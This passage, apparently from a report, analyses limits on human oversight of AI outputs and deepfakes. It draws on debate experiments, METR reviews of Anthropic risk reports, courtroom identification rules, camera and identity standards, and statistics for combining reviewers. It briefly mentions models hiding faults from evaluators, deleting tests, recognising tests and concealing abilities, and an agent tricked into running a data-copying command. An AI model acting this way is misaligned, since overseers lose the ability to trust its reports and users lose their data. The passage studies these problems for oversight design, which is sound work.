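Sometimes a researcher can correct for the partial view. In the example, the apparent difference between the two attempts is 4. A researcher who knows that the evaluator gave the innocent explanation an 80% chance can work out that 4 is 80% of the real difference between doing nothing and failing, so the real difference is 5. This correction works only because some failures are visible. If every failure produced a silent log, evaluators would have no visible failure to compare it with, and a researcher could not infer from their choices how bad they think a failure is. Lang and colleagues show that such ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback and perfect knowledge of what the evaluator believes.

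Lang and colleagues' model is the best support for Premise 4, and it adds a mechanism that the face experiments lack. In the model, the training itself makes faults harder for the evaluator to see, because visible faults get low scores. A video generator, by contrast, may produce a flawless video because its makers wanted realistic video.

### Six pixels chosen by opponents

Seeing only part of the evidence may handicap a reviewer less if someone chooses that part well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a method in which two AI agents argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that the judge can tell which side has the better argument, even when the evidence is too large or too difficult to examine directly.

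The researchers tested the idea on handwritten digits, with a neural network as the judge. They trained the judge to name a digit from six of its pixels, picked at random from those that were not black. It was right 59.4% of the time. Then they let two agents who could see the whole digit pick the pixels. One agent first committed to the true label and the other to a false one. The agents took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had six, and the judge then chose which of the two labels fitted better. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

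| Pixels shown | Chosen at random | Chosen by two agents, who must commit to a label | Chosen by two agents, with no commitment by the liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

In the debates where both agents committed to a digit, the researchers played every image against all nine possible lies and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them worked. The honest agent therefore had to beat the most convincing wrong answer for each image, which is much harder than winning a single two-way choice. Having two digits to choose from, instead of the ten the judge had with random pixels, therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement.

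The honest agent's share of wins fell substantially, to 74.4%, when the liar did not have to commit to one false label and any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the liar. A liar who must stick to one story has fewer ways to respond when the other side reveals evidence against it.

For Premise 2, the experiment means that the amount of evidence can be a poor guide to how well a judge can use it. Six pixels make a very poor picture by the standards of face recognition, yet they were usually enough when an honest agent who could see the full picture chose half of them. But a small selection isn't always safe. If the liar alone had chosen the pixels, the judge would have seen only those that supported the lie, much as the user saw only the agent's account of the converted tests.

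The rules of the game also let agents reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. Irving and colleagues think this is why the liar succeeded most often with the digits 8 and 9, and found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. If the rules had allowed it, an honest agent could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. People who read reports face the same difficulty when the important fact is that something is missing, such as a deleted test.

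In the debate experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a machine, and neither agent could lie about the pixels. They also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. They found that lying was extremely difficult there, but they played only informally and left a proper experiment for later.

### Expertise and outside knowledge

When pictures are poor, knowing a particular face helps far more than general experience with faces. If expertise in AI oversight works the same way, knowing a particular project or system should help more than years in the profession.

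The experiments with reviewers barely test this. Wen and colleagues chose people with relevant experience for both tasks and note that they did not compare more and less capable reviewers. In Anthropic's study, the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands were professionals working in an unfamiliar environment. The study did not compare them with amateurs or with developers working on their own code.

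In theory, an evaluator with enough outside knowledge could judge an AI system without observing it. Lang and colleagues describe an ideal evaluator who knows exactly how the system behaves and how its surroundings respond, and who could therefore judge it correctly by calculating what it would do on average. They call this case unrealistic, and an overseer who knew that much would hardly need to review anything. Real overseers know something about how a system usually behaves, but that knowledge goes out of date when the developer releases a new version.

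In May 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The section, from an earlier Anthropic report, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because it had other evidence, including non-public information from Anthropic. A reader without that information would have been in the stranger's position.

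### A safety report judged inadequate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considered whether its models might cause a disaster by acting against their developers' intentions, a problem known as misalignment. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

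Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

A likelihood ratio can express that doubt about the methods. Suppose the company's tests would give reassuring results for 95% of well-behaved models and 80% of misaligned ones. The ratio would be 80/95, or 0.84, so reassuring results would lower the odds of misalignment by only 16%. The model may be well-behaved, but that conclusion needs other evidence, just as seeing nothing wrong on a blurred video call isn't enough to confirm that the caller is genuine.

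Readers also had access to different evidence. The internal report included examples that were missing from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of all the public material could therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

In November, METR reviewed another section of the August report with much more access. The company supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. The two reviews dealt with different questions, so comparing them doesn't show what the extra access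 contributed to this finding.

Some faults might stay hidden even from an auditor with full access to the records. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may produce the same record as one that would behave well anyway. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on safety tests aren't conclusive, since training may only have taught the model to do well on them. If so, the data available to auditors is limited more by the state of the science than by anything a company has withheld.

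### Rereading, testing and asking

Reviewers of AI outputs have some advantages over people on a video call. They can reread a document or rerun a program as often as they like, which is a reason to expect that the limits on viewing time found in perception experiments don't apply to them in the same form. Viewers of generated pictures gained little from looking for longer than 20 seconds, but a reader can get through only a small part of a long passage in that time.

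Reasoning can also produce stronger evidence than looking. One failed test can prove that a program is wrong, while an odd shadow on a cheek is only slightly more common in fakes than in genuine pictures. A reviewer can get evidence beyond the original output by running the program on a new input, which a viewer can't do with a recording.

The value of further tests depends on whether they really differ from the earlier ones. Suppose a faulty program fails on one input in ten. Three randomly chosen tests have a 27% chance of exposing it, and 34 tests (the average number that the benchmark used to decide which programs were correct) have a 97% chance. Reviewers in a pilot study by Wen and colleagues wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. If training has produced programs that pass simple tests and fail on complicated inputs, 34 simple tests may do no better than three, because they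 share the same blind spot, as do repeated looks at the same smooth cheek.

So being able to run tests removes the limit only for reviewers who have the time and skill to write good ones. In the main experiment, reviewers had ten minutes and were free to run tests, but still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

Asking questions has a similarly mixed record. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, report that earlier debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy on the same collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. They therefore let judges question the debaters between turns and see quotations from the passage, and debate then helped. The quotations probably matter as much as the questions. If an overseer can only ask the AI system about its own work and cannot check the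 answers, the questioning produces more text to judge but may not add any evidence.

Reviewers can make the least use of these advantages when an agent requests permission. In Willison's example, an agent follows a project's ordinary-looking instructions to run a command, which fetches a third-party package that secretly copies the user's data. The command's text doesn't show this, so rereading it would not help, and running it as a test would copy the data. The user could discover the problem by examining the package first, but would have to decide that a routine request deserved that much work.

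## How courts, borders and camera standards set a minimum

The testers who approved dangerous commands decided for themselves how closely to look, and most did not look closely enough. A protocol can instead set in advance the minimum evidence needed for a judgement to count, and require the answer "cannot tell" when there is less. Courts, camera engineers, identity services and forensic examiners already have such rules. Most of the rules deal only with identity, probably because the people who wrote them were worried about honest mistakes and human lookalikes.

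### A fleeting glance in an English court

Fifteen witnesses mistook a man named Adolf Beck for a swindler. According to BHRC (2012), the human rights committee of the English bar, his case did much to bring about the Court of Criminal Appeal in 1907. After the judge Lord Devlin led another inquiry into mistaken identification in the 1970s, the Court of Appeal used *Regina v. Turnbull and Another* (ICLR, 1977) to set out the rules that English judges still follow.

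The rules apply when a case depends wholly or substantially on an identification that the defence says is mistaken. The judge must warn the jury to take special care, and explain that a mistaken witness can be convincing and that several witnesses can all be wrong. The jury considers how long the witness watched, from what distance and in what light, and whether traffic or a crowd got in the way. It also considers whether the witness already knew the accused, how much time passed before the identification, and whether the witness's first description fits the accused. Viewing time, quality of view and familiarity matter in experiments too, but the judges gave no figures for any of them.

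If the identification is good, the jury may convict on it alone. If it is poor, such as when it "depends solely on a fleeting glance" or on a longer look in difficult conditions, the judge must stop the case and direct an acquittal unless other evidence supports the identification. The court gave the example of a witness who glimpses a handbag thief's face, sees him run into a house and later picks the accused out of an identity parade. That is not enough for a jury to consider, but it would be if the house belonged to the accused's father.

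The father's house is evidence separate from the witness's view of the man. It has a large likelihood ratio because few of the men the witness might have picked by mistake would have a father living there. A call-back to a known number helps in the same way, since it doesn't depend on how well anyone saw the caller.

Courts decide case by case whether a view was long enough. In *Regina v Williams (John)* (1994), the court accepted that a police constable's fleeting view could be enough, subject to checks in court. LCCSA's *R v David John Allenby Cassell* (2000), a solicitors' association's summary of an appeal, records that a judge did not need to give the warning because the witness had more than a fleeting glance. Experiments support the general idea that short looks are less reliable, but they can't confirm a cut-off, because the court never specified one.

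The judges in *Turnbull* had in mind a witness who saw a real person. If a relative, close friend or workmate saw the person in satisfactory conditions, they counted that as good evidence, although they wanted juries to know that people sometimes misidentify even those close to them. A clear half-hour video call between an accountant and a deepfake of a colleague would meet that standard.

### The American factors

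US federal courts assess the reliability of eyewitness identifications using five factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Neil v. Biggers* (1972). Seven months after a rape, detectives walked a suspect past the victim at a police station, and she identified him. The Supreme Court accepted that showing her only one man may have been suggestive but found the identification reliable. She had spent up to half an hour with her attacker, in a lit house and under a full moon, and said she had no doubt.

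Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), a judge weighs five factors against the corrupting effect of a suggestive police procedure: how well the witness could see the criminal, how closely they paid attention, how accurate their earlier description was, how certain they were, and how much time passed between the crime and the identification. The judge excludes the identification if the risk of a mistake is too great.

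In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires this test only when the police arranged the suggestive circumstances, so a poor view alone does not trigger it. Otherwise, the jury normally decides how much weight to give a brief sighting, though some states have stricter rules. *Turnbull* therefore comes closer to setting a minimum standard of evidence, because a judge may have to stop a case when the witness had a poor view, even if the police did nothing wrong.

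*Criminal Defendants Have a Due Process Right* (Hagen and Yang, 2016) compares the American factors one by one with psychological findings. Critics have long objected that the court learns about three of them (the view, the attention and the certainty) mostly from the witness whose reliability is in doubt. In 1998, the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him. They told some of those who picked a photograph that they had identified the right man. These people later remembered being more certain, having a better view and paying more attention than people who received no feedback.

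So a suggestive procedure can raise the scores that a judge then uses to excuse it. The earlier description and the elapsed time are safer because police records can confirm them. On a video call, software could record the length and resolution of the view, so nobody would have to rely on a clerk's memory of how well they saw the caller.

### How many pixels a face needs

IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025) is the second edition of IEC 62676-4, an international standard for designing and installing security cameras. It specifies how many pixels should cover each metre of the scene where a person will stand. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a guide from the camera maker Axis, converts these densities into pixels across a face 16 cm wide.

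| Level | What a human viewer should be able to do | Pixels per metre | Pixels across a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | See whether an object is moving | 20 | 3 |
| Outline | See its outline and direction | 40 | 6 |
| Discern | Tell people, vehicles and animals apart | 80 | 12 |
| Perceive | Follow movements, but see no personal characteristics | 125 | 20 |
| Characterise | Describe the type of person, gait and behaviour | 250 | 40 |
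| Validate | Verify a known person | 500 | 80 |
| Scrutinise | Establish identity with high certainty | 1,500 | 240 |

Suppose a camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers a reception desk, and the view is 4 metres wide where visitors stand. The density is 1,920 / 4 = 480 pixels per metre, so a face 0.16 metres wide spans 480 × 0.16 ≈ 77 pixels. That density is just below the "validate" level. Zooming in to a view 3.84 metres wide would reach it, but "scrutinise" would need a view only 1.28 metres wide.

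The 2014 edition had four levels: detect, observe, recognise and identify. It required 125 pixels per metre to recognise someone and 250 to identify them. According to the new edition, a viewer would see no personal characteristics at 125 and could tell only what type of person it is at 250. The highest level now requires six times the old density for identification, which puts 36 times as many pixels on the same face.

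Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* traces the old figure of 250 to an assumption that a person can be clearly identified when their body fills the height of an analogue television screen. SAVE's *A milestone for video security* calls this assumption flawed because even DNA analysis cannot identify anyone with absolute certainty. That is a good reason not to promise certainty, but it doesn't show how many pixels people need to identify someone.

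Experiments don't support a single threshold for everyone either. The faces in Jenkins and Kerr's eye reflections were too small to meet even the "perceive" level, yet classmates usually matched them correctly. Passport officers made mistakes identifying strangers even when they saw them in person.

Falling below a level has no automatic consequence. A designer who notices in time can move the camera, change the lens or use the camera for a less demanding purpose. Axis warns that a camera can fail at the specified density or succeed below it, because light, optics, compression and the viewer's screen also affect the result. The standard also includes a protocol for testing a system with selected faces, both live and recorded, which should be a better guide to performance at a particular site than the pixel count.

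The densities don't help a viewer decide whether a face is authentic. The face in the video-meeting tile described earlier would be about 94 pixels wide, well above the "validate" level, but the tile was too small to show the seam of a face swap.

Pixel counts are also easy to inflate. A NIST (2026) reference document on generative AI and facial images describes GFP-GAN, a program that enlarges poor pictures of faces and appears to restore them. A 20-pixel face enlarged to 240 pixels would pass a simple count, but the added detail would only be an estimate.

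### Checking an applicant over live video

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes rules for checking people's identity before giving them access to online services, chiefly those of federal agencies. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the volume on identity checks in the current version (SP 800-63-4), allows a trained agent to compare an applicant on live video with the portrait on an identity document. The applicant must stay in view during each step, and the video quality must be "sufficient" for the agent to inspect the document and compare the faces. NIST gives no minimum resolution or viewing time.

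NIST does set limits on errors by software.

| Error | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|
| Face-matching software accepts the wrong person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face-matching software rejects the right person | 1 in 100 |
| Remote check for a live person accepts an impostor's mask, photograph or similar fake | Under 7 in 100 |
| Document-checking software accepts a forgery | 1 in 10 |

These limits are far stricter for judging identity than for judging authenticity, presumably because software is better at matching faces than at detecting fakes. No such limit applies to human agents. The Sydney passport officers accepted 14% of photographs of the wrong person, 1,400 times the rate allowed for software. The comparison is rough because the researchers deliberately chose similar-looking people, but an agent as accurate as those officers would still fall far short of the software standard.

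NIST requires organisations to train agents to compare faces and to test them every year. The training must reflect realistic attacks, such as an applicant using a twin's or other relative's document. Yearly tests make sense because people differ so much in ability, but NIST responds to poor results with more training rather than by selecting people who are already good at the task.

Unlike the courts and the camera standard, NIST explicitly considers that the video may be fake. Organisations must check for technical signs that it comes from software instead of a real camera and analyse it for traces of manipulation. Agents learn to watch for long delays, poor synchronisation and mismatched skin tone or resolution, though a bad connection can cause some of these too.

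Agents must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. This gives the agent new evidence that a prerecorded video could not provide. A live face swap might still pass this test, and NIST acknowledges that its technical protections can't stop every such attack.

For the highest of its three levels of assurance, NIST does not allow identity checks over the applicant's own equipment. The applicant must come to a site, where the agent is either in the room or connected through a kiosk that the organisation controls. This sets a minimum that doesn't depend on anyone noticing an artefact.

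Applicants who can't complete the usual process at the lower levels may get help from a "trusted referee", who has extra training and can consider other documents. Depending on the level and the document, an organisation can also confirm identity with a code sent to a verified address or phone number, but it may not rely on personal questions. After every successful check, it must notify the applicant at a verified address and explain how to object, which gives the real person a chance to report an impostor the agent missed.

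### Quality scores for border photographs

Face-recognition software at borders also needs usable pictures. Gentric (2021), of the biometrics company IDEMIA, pointed out that the older international criteria for face photographs mostly lacked a way to measure compliance. EU rules nevertheless required the image-quality software for the Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of visitors crossing its external borders, to be understandable in terms of those criteria. Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) reviewed ways to measure focus, head position, the distance between the eyes and other features in *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)*.

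The standard for such software is now ISO/IEC 29794-5. ISO/IEC (2025) describes its use in taking photographs for identity documents, enrolling people in a system, and judging a new picture immediately. The last is useful at a border gate or photo booth, because the person is still there and can pose again if the score is too low. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025) lists features the software checks, including open eyes, a closed mouth, a neutral expression and nothing covering the face.

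*Face Image Quality* (Busch, 2026) defines a picture's quality as its predicted contribution to the performance of a biometric system. The University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think* explains that a sharp, well-lit photograph may therefore score badly because of a turned head or a patterned background. Neither would stop a friend from recognising the person.

A good quality score also gives only limited protection against an impostor. According to a NIST document quoted by Wayman (2021), quality scores are most useful for predicting when software will fail to match two pictures of the same person. Wrong matches are harder to predict because they should result only from two people looking alike. A minimum score therefore mainly protects honest travellers from rejection.

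The software examines one image, and the standard does not cover pairs or sequences. Two portraits of the same person taken ten years apart could both score well and still be hard to match. Lips that don't fit the speech would not affect the score of a single frame. A portrait from StyleGAN might also score very well, because the software checks whether a picture is sharp, evenly lit and front-facing, not whether the person exists.

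### When examiners decline to compare

Forensic examiners compare faces for criminal investigations and trials. The *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, divides the work into analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. During analysis, the examiner decides whether an image is suitable for comparison, considering its resolution, lighting, focus and angle and whether anything hides the face. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Photographic Comparison for All Disciplines* also tells examiners to check first that the photographs are good enough to complete an examination.

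It is better to judge a picture's quality before comparing the faces, because an examiner who has already noticed a strong resemblance may be reluctant to reject the picture as unusable. A clerk could likewise decide whether a call is clear enough before considering whether the caller looks right.

OSAC gives no minimum number of pixels. The review *Forensic Facial Comparison* suggested 20 pixels across the face for a stranger, a twelfth of what the camera standard recommends for establishing identity with high certainty. The figures differ partly because the first is for when identification becomes possible and the second is for when it should be reliable. Bacci, Briers and Steyn (2024) found that how much of the picture the face filled differed with the outcome of a comparison, so size probably matters, but this doesn't provide a cut-off. In November 2026, NIST's *Facial & Iris Identification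 Subcommittee* still listed a guide to image factors in face comparison as under development.

Checks are least rigorous where people have the least time, such as at a border or entrance. OSAC calls the quick comparison made there an "assessment", the least rigorous of its three categories, and notes that staff often don't document it and rarely have a colleague verify it. *Human Factors in Facial Image Comparison* (OSAC, 2021) calls for more research on how to train people who work under such time limits. OSAC's 2022 guide is about whether two images show the same person, so an examiner would have to establish separately that both are genuine.

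### Two people to confirm an AI match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, and override or stop it. The law sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for a review. An organisation could provide the right controls but give overseers only seconds to use them, although it would be hard to call that oversight effective.

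The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, in which software tries to identify people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes the latest amendments, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where it considers the two-person check disproportionate.

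A second person helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each accepted 14% of wrong matches, as the Sydney officers did, and their errors were independent, both would accept only 2%. But if both see the same blurred frame, they may well make the same mistake, as the crowd verdicts on compressed videos suggest. The software also selects the most similar faces it can find, which makes the task harder than an ordinary passport check. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more correct matches. If each person wrongly rejected 6% of them, again independently, the pair would lose about 12%.

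In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Even then, they won't cover most of the checks discussed here, because the Act's list of high-risk systems leaves out software whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a tool that compares an applicant's face with a passport photo.

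Article 14 also doesn't require the two people to establish that the footage is genuine. A different part of the Act requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, providers of generators on the market before August 2026 have had to comply since 2 December 2026. A mark could help an overseer if it survives compression and the checking software looks for it, but an impersonator can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

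## How an oversight protocol can set its own minimum

Courts, camera engineers and identity services each apply one standard to a wide range of cases, but an organisation that knows roughly how much harm its mistakes cause can work out a minimum standard for each kind of decision. Sometimes the calculation shows that no amount of time spent examining the evidence would be enough, and the reviewer needs a different kind of evidence.

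### Starting from the loss

Suppose an apparent executive asks a clerk on a video call to transfer $250,000. The clerk could phone the real executive to confirm, which would cost about $50 in staff time and delay. If p is the probability that the caller is an impersonator, skipping the phone call loses p × $250,000 on average. If phoning would expose any impersonator, the clerk should skip it only when

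p × 250,000 < 50, which means p < 1/5,000

If one such caller in 1,000 is fake, skipping the phone call loses an average of $250, five times the cost of the call. Skipping it is justified only if the evidence lowers the odds of a fake from 1:999 to 1:4,999, which requires a likelihood ratio of 999/4,999, or about 0.2.

One look at a video provides much weaker evidence. Participants in the test by Shykula and colleagues judged 47.4% of the new fakes and 76.0% of the genuine clips to be genuine, so a "genuine" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.474/0.760, or 0.62. Three independent "genuine" verdicts lower the ratio to 0.24 and four lower it to 0.15, so the clerk would need four.

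All four viewers would also have to agree. At these rates, they would agree on only 33% of genuine calls, and the clerk would still have to phone about the rest. The average cost per request would be about $46, with $33 for phone calls and $13 for fakes that all four viewers missed. Phoning every time costs $50, so asking the four viewers is worthwhile only if they charge no more than about $1 each.

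The table shows the largest payment for which a single verdict of "genuine" justifies skipping the phone call, still assuming that one caller in 1,000 is fake.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of "genuine" | Largest payment without a phone call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $50,000 |
| A voice clip of about three seconds (Ivory and colleagues) | 0.86 | $58,000 |
| A silent five-second video (Shykula and colleagues) | 0.62 | $80,000 |
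| A photograph seen for one second (Kamali and colleagues) | 0.39 | $128,000 |
| A photograph seen for 20 seconds (Kamali and colleagues) | 0.23 | $214,000 |

These limits are generous because they come from experiments in which participants knew they were looking for fakes. By this calculation, listening to a short voice clip hardly changes what a clerk should do.

The share of fake callers is usually the least certain figure. If it were one in 10,000, the clerk could release $250,000 without phoning or even looking closely. But large, urgent requests are probably fake more often than ordinary calls, so an organisation should estimate the rate for that kind of request.

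The loss may also exceed the payment. *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of security leaders by Pindrop, a company that sells deepfake detection. Among organisations with a confirmed or suspected attack, nearly half put the total cost, including repairs and staff time, at $500,000 or more. Pindrop benefits from high figures, and some of the suspected attacks may not have involved deepfakes. A loss of $500,000 would lower the threshold for phoning to 1 in 10,000.

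### Combining looks

If several reviewers rate how suspicious an item seems and their errors are independent, averaging n ratings multiplies d′ by √n. To call no more than 5% of fakes genuine and 5% of genuine items fake, the two bell curves must be 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations apart. The number of ratings needed is therefore

n = (3.29 / d′)²

This gives 15 looks for faces (d′ = 0.85) and 271 for voices (d′ = 0.20) at the average sensitivities that Ivory and colleagues measured. Counting yes-or-no votes takes more looks than averaging ratings, because it ignores how suspicious each reviewer was. Faces would need about two dozen instead of 15.

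Real reviewers rarely make independent errors, since they see the same recording. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two reviewers, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The sensitivity of the average rating is then

d′ₙ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

As n grows, this approaches d′/√ρ and never exceeds it. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for repeated looks at a picture, with ρ as the share of the noise fixed in the picture. The table shows the resulting error rates for unbiased reviewers with a d′ of 0.85.

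| Reviewers | Independent errors | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 17% | 21% | 26% |
| 15 | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 11% | 22% |
| No limit | 0% | 9% | 22% |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of even 0.1, the error rate never falls below about 9%, however many reviewers the organisation hires. If reaching a target error rate would take n independent reviews, reviewers whose errors have a correlation above 1/n can't reach it. For a 5% error rate, the correlation limit is 1/15 for the faces and 1/271 for the voices.

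### What happens when people pool their judgements

Postiglione and colleagues collected about six ratings of each video and averaged them, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 89.0% on DF40 and from 78.4% to 92.8% on CharadesDF. If the raters were unbiased and equally able, these gains would imply a correlation between their errors of about 0.14 on DF40 and 0.15 on CharadesDF. Even an unlimited crowd would then misjudge about 4% of the DF40 videos and 2% of the CharadesDF videos. These estimates are rough because raters do differ in ability, but they suggest that a correlation of 0.1 is realistic.

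Pooling can also make detection worse. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) collected ten judgements on each of 96 videos with sound, taking 36 fake and 12 genuine videos from each of two collections, AV-Deepfake1M and TMC. They then took a majority vote and counted a tie as "genuine".

| | AV-Deepfake1M | TMC |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 7 seconds | 56 seconds |
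| Fakes caught by one person | 45% | 63% |
| Fakes caught by majority vote | 28% | 56% |
| Genuine videos called fake by one person | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Genuine videos called fake by majority vote | 8% | 8% |

The majority caught fewer fakes than individuals did in both collections, but probably for different reasons. Ten independent people who each have a 45% chance of noticing a fake would produce a majority for "fake" only 27% of the time, which is close to the AV-Deepfake1M result. The voting rule therefore explains most of that loss, and requiring fewer votes would catch more fakes but also cause more false alarms. On TMC, ten independent people who each have a 63% chance would produce a majority for "fake" 71% of the time. The actual majority caught only 56%, presumably because most viewers missed the same fakes. As Soprano and colleagues point out, combining judgements can't recover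 fakes that most viewers miss.

The researchers also tried weighting each person's judgement by how well they did on other videos. This caught more fakes in both collections but raised the false alarm rate to 25% on AV-Deepfake1M and 17% on TMC. Each collection has only 12 genuine videos, so one video changes that rate by about eight percentage points.

People were poor at explaining their suspicions. When they correctly flagged a TMC video in which only the sound was fake, they blamed the picture alone 72% of the time and the sound alone 1% of the time. A protocol should therefore let a reviewer report that something is wrong without having to say what. On TMC, people agreed fairly well on when the flaw occurred, so a second reviewer could start at the moment the first one identified.

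Software may make different mistakes from people. When Postiglione and colleagues gave people and detectors equal weight, accuracy on DF40 rose from 89.0% for people alone to 94.1%. On the phone-quality videos in CharadesDF, accuracy was 92.8% for people alone and 92.4% for the combination, because even the pooled detectors were right only 60.7% of the time.

The combination did eliminate confident errors, meaning ratings more than 0.7 from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Individuals made such errors on 19% of DF40 videos and 17% of CharadesDF videos. But averaging pulls ratings towards the middle, so it reduces confident errors even when the verdict is wrong. The pooled detectors misjudged 39% of the CharadesDF videos but made confident errors on only 0.9%. Averaging is still useful if the protocol treats a rating near the middle as "cannot tell".

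Postiglione and colleagues also found no video on which people and detectors were both confidently wrong. This is weaker evidence of complementary skills than it sounds. On DF40, pooled human judgments were confidently wrong on 19 of about 1,000 videos and pooled detector judgments on one, so an overlap would have been very unlikely even if the errors were unrelated.

A team that combines people with software should record each person's verdict before showing them the software's. Soprano and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading output from a detector pushed people towards the wrong answer. If reviewers copy the detector, their errors become more correlated with its errors.

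### When to stop looking

Requiring a fixed number of observations wastes effort on easy cases. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that can stop early. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* describes how the tester updates the total evidence after each observation and stops when it crosses an upper or lower bound. The diffusion model of human decisions works in much the same way.

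Let R be the product of the likelihood ratios of all looks so far, a the acceptable false alarm rate, and m the acceptable share of missed fakes. Wald's rule is:

- Answer "fake" if R is at least (1 − m)/a.
- Answer "genuine" if R is at most m/(1 − a).
- Otherwise, look again.

If both error rates are 5%, the bounds are 19 and 1/19. At the rates from the five-second videos, each verdict of "fake" multiplies R by 2.19 and each verdict of "genuine" multiplies it by 0.62. R would reach the upper bound after four "fake" verdicts in a row, or the lower bound after seven "genuine" verdicts in a row. Four of each would leave R at 3.5, which is between the bounds and so supports neither answer.

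Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, of all tests with the same error rates, this test needs the fewest observations on average. For graded ratings with a d′ of 0.85, it takes an average of about 7 looks instead of 15. The actual average is slightly above 7 because the last look usually carries R past the bound. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) gives precise bounds on the average saving when evidence arrives continuously.

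The test also protects against a reviewer who keeps looking until something seems wrong. For a genuine item, the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many times the reviewer looks.

Wald's original test sets no limit on the number of looks, but a protocol needs one. If R is still between the bounds after, say, eight looks, the reviewer should answer "cannot tell". Without that option, a tired reviewer would have to guess in the cases where the evidence is weakest.

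An organisation can also base the bounds on its losses. In the $250,000 example, the clerk may stop looking and pay once R falls to 0.2. After any other result, the clerk phones the executive, so the upper bound only saves the clerk from further looks. Reaching the upper bound does not justify an accusation when fakes are this rare.

The calculations assume independent looks with known likelihood ratios. If reviewers share errors, multiplying their ratios exaggerates the evidence and the test stops too soon. Kimura and Moehlis (2012), in *Group Decision-Making Models for Sequential Tasks*, extend the test to groups of independent observers with different abilities. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (2023) reports that, among equally able observers, those who decide first are as accurate as the rest when their evidence is independent, but less accurate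 when it overlaps. A team whose reviewers have overlapping evidence would therefore lose accuracy by acting on the first answer.

### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

All these calculations need hit and false alarm rates, and published experiments are a poor substitute for an organisation's own figures. An organisation can measure its hit rate with seeded cases, which are fakes or faults it plants among the real work, such as the commands Anthropic planted. Measuring the false alarm rate also requires items known to be genuine.

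Reviewers should see seeded cases on their usual screens, with their usual workload and interruptions. Soprano and colleagues cut each session from eight videos to four after a pilot in which longer assignments seemed to make people miss more fakes. An organisation should therefore seed cases late in a shift as well as early.

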